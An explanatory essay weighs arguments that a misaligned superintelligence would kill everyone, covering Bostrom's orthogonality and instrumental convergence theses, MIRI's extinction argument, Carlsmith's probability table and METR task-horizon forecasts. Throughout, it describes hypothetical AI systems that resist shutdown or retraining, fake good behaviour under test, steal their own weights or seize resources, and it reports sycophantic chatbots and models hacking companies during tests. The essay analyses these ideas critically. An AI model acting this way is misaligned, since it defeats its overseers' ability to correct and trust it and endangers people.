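# Misaligned superintelligence as a cause of human extinction, and the dispute over whether it or climate and social collapse comes first

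## What superintelligence, misalignment and extinction mean

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would outperform the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, from proving theorems to running a company. Some researchers argue that if anyone builds such a system before learning how to give it the right goals, it will kill everyone. Others doubt that the technology is close, or that it would kill everyone. Still others expect climate change or social collapse to do its damage sooner. These groups often misunderstand each other, partly because people use "AGI", "doom" and "existential risk" to mean different things.

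### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can, which covers roughly anything a person can do at a desk with a computer and a phone. Some writers set a higher threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reserves the term for AI that handles most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A system that matched the average accountant, translator and programmer would count as AGI under the first definition but not the second. People can therefore disagree about whether the same system is AGI, and a few writers hold that AGI already exists.

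Superintelligence (ASI) lies beyond both thresholds. Machines already surpass humans in some fields, such as chess, where for many years no human champion has had a realistic chance against the best programs. A superintelligence would be ahead in nearly everything, including engineering, persuasion, military planning and AI research itself. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice, but a system that beat the best specialists by a small margin in every field would also meet the definition. Claims about what a superintelligence could do to humanity often depend on how large a lead the speaker has in mind.

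In this debate, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. The 2,778 experts who answered a 2023 survey put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. This places half of the probability before that date, rather than predicting that it will happen in that year. It doesn't specify how much of the probability falls in the next five years, which matters most when comparing AI with a slower danger. Estimates have shortened quickly since then, and Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

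### How models get their goals

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called "weights". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are built. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network an immense quantity of text and other data. A language model is trained to predict what comes next in a passage. After each wrong guess, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. The process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has learned grammar, facts and styles of reasoning and can continue almost any text, but is not specialised for any particular task.

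Developers then turn the base model into an assistant or an agent through further training, much of it reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring process rates the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score reflects what human raters prefer; for mathematics and computer code it can come from an automatic check of the answer. Developers never enter the model's goals directly. They do describe in plain English how they want a model to behave, but the description serves only as training material or as text for the model to read, and nothing guarantees that the weights will end up matching it. Training rewards behaviour, and quite different inner tendencies can produce the same behaviour while the test conditions last, just as a new employee may be polite by nature or only because the manager is in the room.

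An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Having a goal in this sense does not imply consciousness; a chess program has the goal of checkmate in that it picks moves that lead there. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a system can acquire the wrong goal. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want, as a call centre does when it pays staff per call closed and they start hanging up on customers. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. Second, a model may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had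 learned to reach a place rather than to get a coin, and its performance in training had not revealed this. The experiment makes it plausible that AI systems can acquire unintended goals, but this was a harmless mistake by a small system in a game, and it takes much more argument to show that a far more capable system would acquire goals that put it in conflict with humanity.

Misuse is a different problem from misalignment. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, experts generally worry about people turning powerful AI into a weapon and about people losing control of it. An AI that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is doing what its user asked, so whether to call it misaligned depends on whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The extinction argument mostly concerns a system whose goals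 conflict with everyone's.

### Extinction, loss of control and collapse

Extinction means the death of every human being. An event that killed 99 people in every 100 would not be extinction, because about 80 million would still be alive, roughly the population of Germany.

Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as an irreversible loss of control to AI. People who fear this outcome imagine humans living like chimpanzees in a reserve, alive and perhaps comfortable but with no say in whether the reserve continues. A temporary loss of control is not an existential catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either impossible or extremely costly, and only the impossible cases are clearly existential.

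Societal collapse is a rapid, lasting and widespread loss of population, institutions and economic complexity that leaves survivors. Roman Britain is a regional example. In the fifth century it lost its coinage, its pottery industry and most of its town life within a few decades, but people went on living there. A global collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered from it.

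Popular discussion often reduces all of this to a single number, "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Axios notes that some people who give a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. That alone makes the published figures hard to compare. Elon Musk has put the number at around 20%, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, but has also called all such figures wild guesses.

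Suppose one person's 20% risk estimate consists of 2% for extinction, 13% for permanent loss of control and 5% for collapse, while another person's 10% is all extinction. The second person's total is half as large, but they think extinction is five times as likely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* mixes up these categories. It cites a 5% figure for existential risk, the low end of the researcher David Dalrymple's range, and in the next sentence treats it as a one-in-20 chance of human extinction. It then uses that figure to rank AI above some estimates of the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics. That ranking may be right, but it needs to compare the same outcome for every risk. A climate disaster that kills a billion people should be counted separately from an event that kills everyone.

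### From Good to the alarm of September 2026

Bengio and colleagues trace worry about superintelligence to founding figures of computing, including Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This idea is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

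For decades few people worked on that condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out how a machine might pass from human-level ability to something far beyond it, and why its makers might then be unable to correct it. The subject reached a much larger public after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It gave no probability or date, which helped people with very different views to sign. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, took a much more definite position in their book *If Anyone Builds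 It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis.

By the summer of 2026, people with this concern could point to some actual incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems, as Maxwell (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI development.

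On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three.

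News coverage treated these posts as one warning, though they make different claims. Coxon reported what other people believe and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a personal probability that AI will kill all humans within ten years. That figure covers any way this could happen, and the quoted post does not distinguish misaligned systems from misused ones. Marks included outcomes other than extinction.

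Hubinger was describing future models, and he rates the risk from those of 2026 as low. In an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judged most language models at the time "pretty well aligned" and explained why he remained very worried about later ones. The two views are consistent if the hard part of alignment is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI before resigning in 2024, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models are not yet really superhuman. By that reasoning, the behaviour of today's models, good or bad, is only weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

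Critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that favour incumbents. That charge fits Coxon poorly, since he told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic when they spoke, so the same defence does not apply to them, though saying publicly that their employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence seems unlikely to help sell its products. The posts show that well-placed people sincerely hold these beliefs, but include no calculation behind the 10% that an outsider could check.

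The size of the audience for Coxon's post is not evidence that its warning is true. The post passed 100 million views within days, while a very similar one by Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, because public opinion had already turned against data centres, and to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, said that fear sells and that Coxon had stumbled into a powder keg.

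### Three questions that people run together

The question of whether a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone is about what would happen if one existed. Someone can answer yes and still believe that nobody will build one for a century.

Whether superintelligence is near depends on engineering, money and the pace of research. Someone can expect it by 2030 and still expect it to be obedient, or at least containable.

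Two people can give the same probability of extinction but disagree about how likely a misaligned superintelligence is to appear and how likely it would be to kill everyone. For example, both might put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%. One gives a 10% chance that a misaligned superintelligence appears in that time and is nearly sure it would kill everyone. The other gives an 80% chance that it appears and a 12.5% chance that it would then kill everyone. If both learned that such a system was certain to arrive within the decade, the first person's estimate would rise to nearly 100%, but the second's would rise only to 12.5%.

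Whether another disaster would come first is a question about order, and the first disaster could be much less deadly than a later one. Climate change is already under way, but its present harms are far from extinction, so anyone comparing the two risks has to specify which harm they mean. An earlier disaster could also change the answers to the other questions, including whether superintelligence is built at all. Training a frontier model takes chip factories, power stations and a great deal of money, and a society that had lost those to a collapse in the 2030s would be unable to build a superintelligence in the 2040s.

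## The argument that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. They think it would be extremely good at something its makers never intended, and would kill people because they were in the way, not because it hated them or had malfunctioned. The argument depends on several premises, most of them older than today's language models, and anyone who rejects one of them need not accept the conclusion. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) assigns a probability to each premise of a related argument and arrives at a far lower overall probability than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

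### Intelligence and goals can come apart

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis answers a common first reaction, that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also be wise enough to see that it shouldn't kill anyone. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A very intelligent system could therefore use all of its skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Carlsmith gives the smaller example of a machine programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, without changing its goal to winning.

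Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the possibility that there are objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understood them would feel moved to act on them. He replies that even then, a system might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts.

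That reply works because the definition of intelligence leaves out moral insight, which also makes the thesis quite modest. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might be hard in practice. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with a related point, that high intelligence and certain goals might still tend to occur together even if nothing forces them to. The thesis therefore removes one reason not to worry about superintelligence, but the case for worrying has to rest on what training does.

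### Why training would give it the wrong goals

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument first requires the system to have goals. *The Problem*, a statement of the argument by MIRI, the institute where both work, treats having goals as part of being good at long tasks. To finish a large engineering project, a system must notice each obstacle, find a way round it and keep going. The chess program Stockfish already does this on a small scale. It abandons a plan when the opponent blocks it, but keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that a mind "being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want".

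The next premise is that developers can't choose a superintelligence's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers run the training, but they can't work out from the resulting billions of weights how the AI will behave. Kraus reports that the book compares them to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour. A goal that only happened to coincide with high scores can survive training unnoticed, as in the coin experiment.

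The main analogy is with evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so natural selection produced squirrels with an urge to hide nuts. It didn't give them an understanding of winter or a plan to pass on their genes. Human taste has a similar history. For our ancestors, sweetness was a fair sign of nutritious food, and good nutrition helped them have children. Evolution gave people a liking for sweetness, which was much easier than giving them a concept of nutrition. Once people had the intelligence and technology to make food to their own liking, they filled shops with sweets and fizzy drinks that make them less healthy, and their liking for sweetness no longer reliably led them to nutritious food.

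The book makes the same point with sucralose, an artificial sweetener with almost no food value. Yudkowsky and Soares also use ice cream to argue that knowing exactly how a mind was trained doesn't tell you what it will end up wanting. *And it was surprisingly good*, a review of the book, explains that aliens who had studied human evolution closely might predict a craving for fat, sugar and salt. They might then guess that people's favourite food would be bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they wouldn't guess ice cream.

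Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see early signs of this in chatbots that flatter their users. Developers wanted the models to be helpful, but the training data fitted two targets equally well: doing what is good for the user, and doing what wins the user's approval. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the models have learned something closer to the second. This differs from the older worry that an AI would follow its instructions too literally, like a genie granting a wish. MIRI calls choosing a safe goal "outer alignment" and getting any particular goal into the system "inner alignment". It considers inner alignment the more basic problem because, in its view, developers are nowhere near being able to give a system a goal they have chosen.

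The analogy has weak points. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that sucralose shows nearly the reverse of what the book's argument requires. In a rich country, a love of sugar makes people obese and harms their fertility, so a sweetener without the calories brings them closer to what evolution selected for. Contraception would be a better example, since people who use it understand reproduction perfectly well and choose to avoid it. Kraus raises the deeper difficulty that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can stop training, test the system in situations designed to expose a bad goal and change the procedure. The human case shows that a selection process can produce minds that pursue something other than what they were selected for, but not how far a supervised process would miss, and the argument depends on a large miss.

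### Why almost any goal would make survival and resources useful

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that some of a superintelligence's behaviour can be predicted without knowing its final goal. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to tend to protect themselves, improve themselves, guard their goals against alteration and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate aims help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because the trouble from not doing so would interfere with nearly everything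 else they want.

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running and a 5% chance if someone switches it off. It then has a reason to avoid being switched off, whether the task is curing a disease or counting sand. The same reasoning applies to its goals. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer of them if engineers retrain it to pursue something else, so it has a reason to prevent the retraining. Developers now correct a model's faults by training it further, but MIRI concludes that a powerful system with the wrong goal would treat that correction as an obstacle.

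Bostrom adds greater intelligence, better technology and more resources to the list of useful things. An agent with a small goal might still keep wanting more of them. If it wanted only to make 32 paperclips, it could make them and then use more resources to check that there were 32, then to check that check, and so on. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would have no reason to stop unless using the resources had some drawback for it or it had something better to do.

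These aims have exceptions too. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. One with reliable advisers might see little need to become more intelligent. Bostrom also accepts that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if resources are hard to reach or equally powerful rivals hold them. The thesis is most convincing for a system with a long lead over everyone else. Critics dispute whether training would produce agents that reason this way at all.

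### How people would die

Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not stop a misaligned superintelligence from taking the resources it wanted. Kraus reports that they compare the contest to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. As a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about 192 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that they would make less than 192 years of progress in that time, since experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. But it argues that fast thinkers would run simulations, plan each test as carefully as the designers of a space probe do, and work with tiny machines or microbes that give quick results. They could also prepare several attacks at once, and only one would have to succeed. Whether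 any of those attacks could reach everyone is a separate dispute about physical means.

MIRI gives several reasons why a superintelligence would kill people. People could create a serious rival by building a second superintelligence with different goals, and killing them first would remove that danger. People also depend on air, water, sunlight and food, which a superintelligence could use as matter or energy for other purposes. It might also kill people as a side effect of something else it was doing. If it built factories that could copy themselves, they could keep doubling in number until their waste heat made the Earth too hot for life, perhaps within months.

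These reasons don't all depend on the same facts. A superintelligence that had people securely under guard would no longer have a motive to kill them for fear of a rival, but it would still have a use for the land and sunlight. Waste heat could kill everyone without any hostility or fighting, but only if industry expanded on a scale nobody has seen.

One hope is that a superintelligence would find people worth trading with. The economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. MIRI answers that this gives the stronger party a reason to trade only while it gains more from trading than from taking what the other has. Horses did useful work before the car, but afterwards their owners sent many of them to be made into glue. *But why would the AI kill us?*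 accepts that horses still exist because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having people around more than anything else it could make from the same materials would not kill them, but the piece objects that nobody knows how to build such an AI.

One objection is that a misaligned superintelligence might care about people a little, and that this would be enough, since a billionth of the universe's resources would support a great many human lives. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a faint preference for "free people getting what they want" would hold up against the system's other preferences. Conservationists who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit people to suit itself. It might hold them forever to the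 moral opinions of the 2020s, or count worms as people and build a paradise for worms.

Several of these futures would be dreadful, but some of them still contain living people. The examples therefore give more support to the claim that nearly good goals could end very badly than to the claim in the book's title that everyone dies.

### Why there would be no second attempt

Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching them fail, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could learn this way from an AI that kills everyone. *A Closer Look at Before and After* divides the history of AI at the point where a system, or several together, could kill everyone if they preferred to. Researchers have to solve alignment Before that point, and the solution has to keep working After it, in conditions nobody could test. MIRI compares this to testing whether someone can be trusted with great power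 by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A person who intended to abuse real power would play nicely, and a superintelligence with the same intention would behave well in tests.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to building space probes, whose defects often show up only after launch, when nobody can reach them to make repairs. But engineers sometimes land a probe on another planet at the first attempt, because they understand the physics well enough to calculate what they can't test beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that AI researchers lack this kind of understanding.

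Kraus questions the sharp line between Before and After. If AI systems improve gradually, each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, and researchers can use one generation to help test the next. Commenters on *The Problem* similarly object that MIRI's reasoning depends on a very fast rise from near-human ability to superintelligence. Even a gradual rise would include a first system with a real chance of taking over, so some untested step would remain. How dangerous that step is depends on how much the system differs from the last one people tested safely, because earlier tests are good evidence about a nearly identical system but may be nearly worthless for a far more capable one.

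### Why they call the outcome predictable

Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a detailed story about an AI called Sable, which steals its own weights and starts a pandemic, but they don't offer it as a forecast. They claim to know where events would end without knowing how they would get there, much as someone playing chess against Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the book's comparison to physics, where nobody can calculate the exact path but "we know where almost all paths lead". Bostrom had drawn the same distinction between an intelligent agent's aims, which we might be able to predict, and its particular actions, which we probably couldn't.

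This kind of prediction is ordinary. An insurer can't tell which of its customers will die this year but can predict quite accurately how many will. But the insurer has records of millions of earlier deaths, and a chess player can look up thousands of Stockfish's games. Nobody has such records for superintelligences, so the claim about "almost all paths" has to come from the premises, above all the one about training.

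MIRI compares the range of possible goals to a lottery in which most tickets lose, since most states of the world that an AI might aim for have no people in them. That may well be true of conceivable goals, but developers don't pick from these at random. They train on human writing and reject models that behave badly. The more these efforts shape an AI's goals, the less the risk depends on how many conceivable goals leave no room for people. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon, a figure based on their confidence in the whole argument rather than on a calculation.

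### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wanted an argument whose parts people could dispute separately. He asks how likely it is that AI systems with three properties will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand well enough how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

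| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.520 |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.135 |
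| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith gives his two lowest probabilities to the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expects perfect alignment to be very difficult but suspects that developers may not need it. They might train out most of the power-seeking they can observe, limit what a system can do and watch it closely. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of everyone on Earth permanently losing power. After damage on that scale, companies would withdraw products and governments might ban whole classes of systems.

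Fairly small disagreements about the separate premises make a large difference to the total.

| Change to the published figures | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 becomes certain | 7.9% |
| Premise 3 rises from 0.40 to 0.60 | 7.7% |
| Premise 5 falls from 0.40 to 0.20 | 2.6% |
| Premises 1 to 5 each fall by 0.10 | 1.8% |
| Premises 1 to 5 each rise by 0.10 | 12.0% |

Two people who differ by only 20 percentage points on each of the first five premises, and agree on the last, can end up with totals that differ more than sixfold. Carlsmith tried low and high values of his own and got totals ranging from about 1% to about 40%. He also admits his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

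In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the individual premises. The increase needn't reflect a dramatic change of mind, since adding eight percentage points to each of the first five premises would bring the total to 10.3%.

Carlsmith discusses some of the ways that multiplying probabilities can mislead. People hesitate to give any single claim a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to push the total down. When they judge a later premise, they may also fail to imagine properly a world in which the earlier ones have come true. And a catastrophe could happen by a route that doesn't fit all six premises, so 5% is a lower limit, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. To see whether the number of steps was distorting the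 result, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent, so the match does not independently confirm the estimate.

### What each version needs

The 5% and MIRI's 90% are probabilities of different events. Carlsmith's figure allows for the chance that nobody will be able to build dangerous systems by 2070, or will have much reason to. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with "if anyone builds it", which takes his first two premises as given. Setting both of those to 1 leaves 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. For the remaining four premises to multiply to 90%, they would have to average about 97% each. Most of the gap therefore remains when both sides assume that the technology arrives. It comes from their disagreement about how hard alignment is and whether people would recover from failures.

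Even this comparison isn't exact. Carlsmith's systems need to beat the best humans only at some important tasks, so they may fall well short of superintelligence, and a stronger system would be harder to contain. His estimate also includes outcomes other than extinction, so his probability of extinction alone must be lower.

Because Carlsmith claims less, he can drop several assumptions that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. He doesn't assume that AI will improve suddenly or that one system will come to dominate the world. Many competing AI systems could together leave people powerless, just as humans have power over chimpanzees without any single human ruling them. He also doesn't need the premise about a single attempt. He expects weaker systems to give warnings by lying or by breaking out of their test environments, and he thinks people might see these warnings and still fail to act. He compares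 this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching consensus in the 1980s, but emissions kept rising.

However, his version requires people to fail repeatedly, by putting flawed systems into use, suffering enormous damage and then not managing to correct the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's version requires only one failure, but it also requires a much more powerful machine and near certainty that its goals will be wrong.

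Both versions allow for a system that behaves well until it is free to do otherwise. Such a system must know something about its own situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with this as a separate premise, that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

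### A conditional claim

These premises don't establish when a superintelligence will exist. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls extinction the default consequence of building one but describes the date as "highly uncertain". MIRI would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his cutoff because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, and he says his main arguments don't depend on it. A later cutoff would raise his overall probability because the first premise would have more time to come true.

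The claim also depends on how the AI is built. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would be a death sentence if people built it "using anything remotely like modern methods" and with today's level of understanding. He and Yudkowsky do not say that a safe superintelligence is impossible, but MIRI thinks learning to build one could take several generations of researchers. If researchers used a long delay to learn how to give a machine the goals they intend, the argument would no longer apply to what they built.

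## The case that superintelligence is near

The argument that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone is urgent only if someone is likely to build one soon. By late 2026, a number of well-informed people expected one within a few years, and some thought it could arrive in 2027. Their case rests mainly on measured growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and on signs that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

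### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this figure is calculated. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The model attempts each task six times, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped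 curve to the results, running from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model usually finishes much faster. The model succeeds about half the time at that length, but this is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The task must also be a single piece of work. METR has in mind something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

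The people METR times start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would. Someone who already knew it would finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon represents less work than an experienced employee does in an eight-hour day. METR also warns that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

### Where the trend leads

From 2019 the horizon doubled about every seven months, roughly tripling each year. Since 2024 it has doubled every 3.6 months, or grown about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Even specialists underestimated this growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from five for a model released two and a half months earlier.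 The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few very long tasks to measure such a capable model well.

On 20 November, METR updated the measure with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time is still about 3.6 months.

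Suppose, then, that the horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, so reaching it would take about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). At 3.6 months each, that is a little over 20 months.

| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (170 hours) | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | March 2030 |
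| Three working years (6,000 hours) | January 2029 | February 2031 |

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that the starting figure is right and that success on METR's tasks carries over to other work. An error in the starting figure matters least. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move every date in the faster column by only about four months. Every variation in the reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

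But past growth may not continue, even if it was measured reliably. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing budget. A small budget item can grow tenfold in a year much more easily than a large one. If Faisal's figure is right, no slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

The assumption about other work is the weakest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal figures from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon for its own real work and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-work horizons were 33 times shorter but doubled at the same rate, each date in the faster column would be about 18 months later. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would delay the dates further.

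### Mathematics and the rest of human work

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems. These are seven famous math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

AI had also become very useful in ordinary programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) notes that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

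Yet a machine could lead the world in mathematics without being a superintelligence, which would have to lead in nearly everything else too. Mathematics suits today's training methods unusually well. The problems are fully stated, a computer can check the answers, and a correct proof is just as valuable after a thousand failed attempts. Reinforcement learning depends on scoring each attempt, which the computer's check makes possible. No such score exists for choosing a new line of research, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

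METR's new tests included some work of this less definite kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

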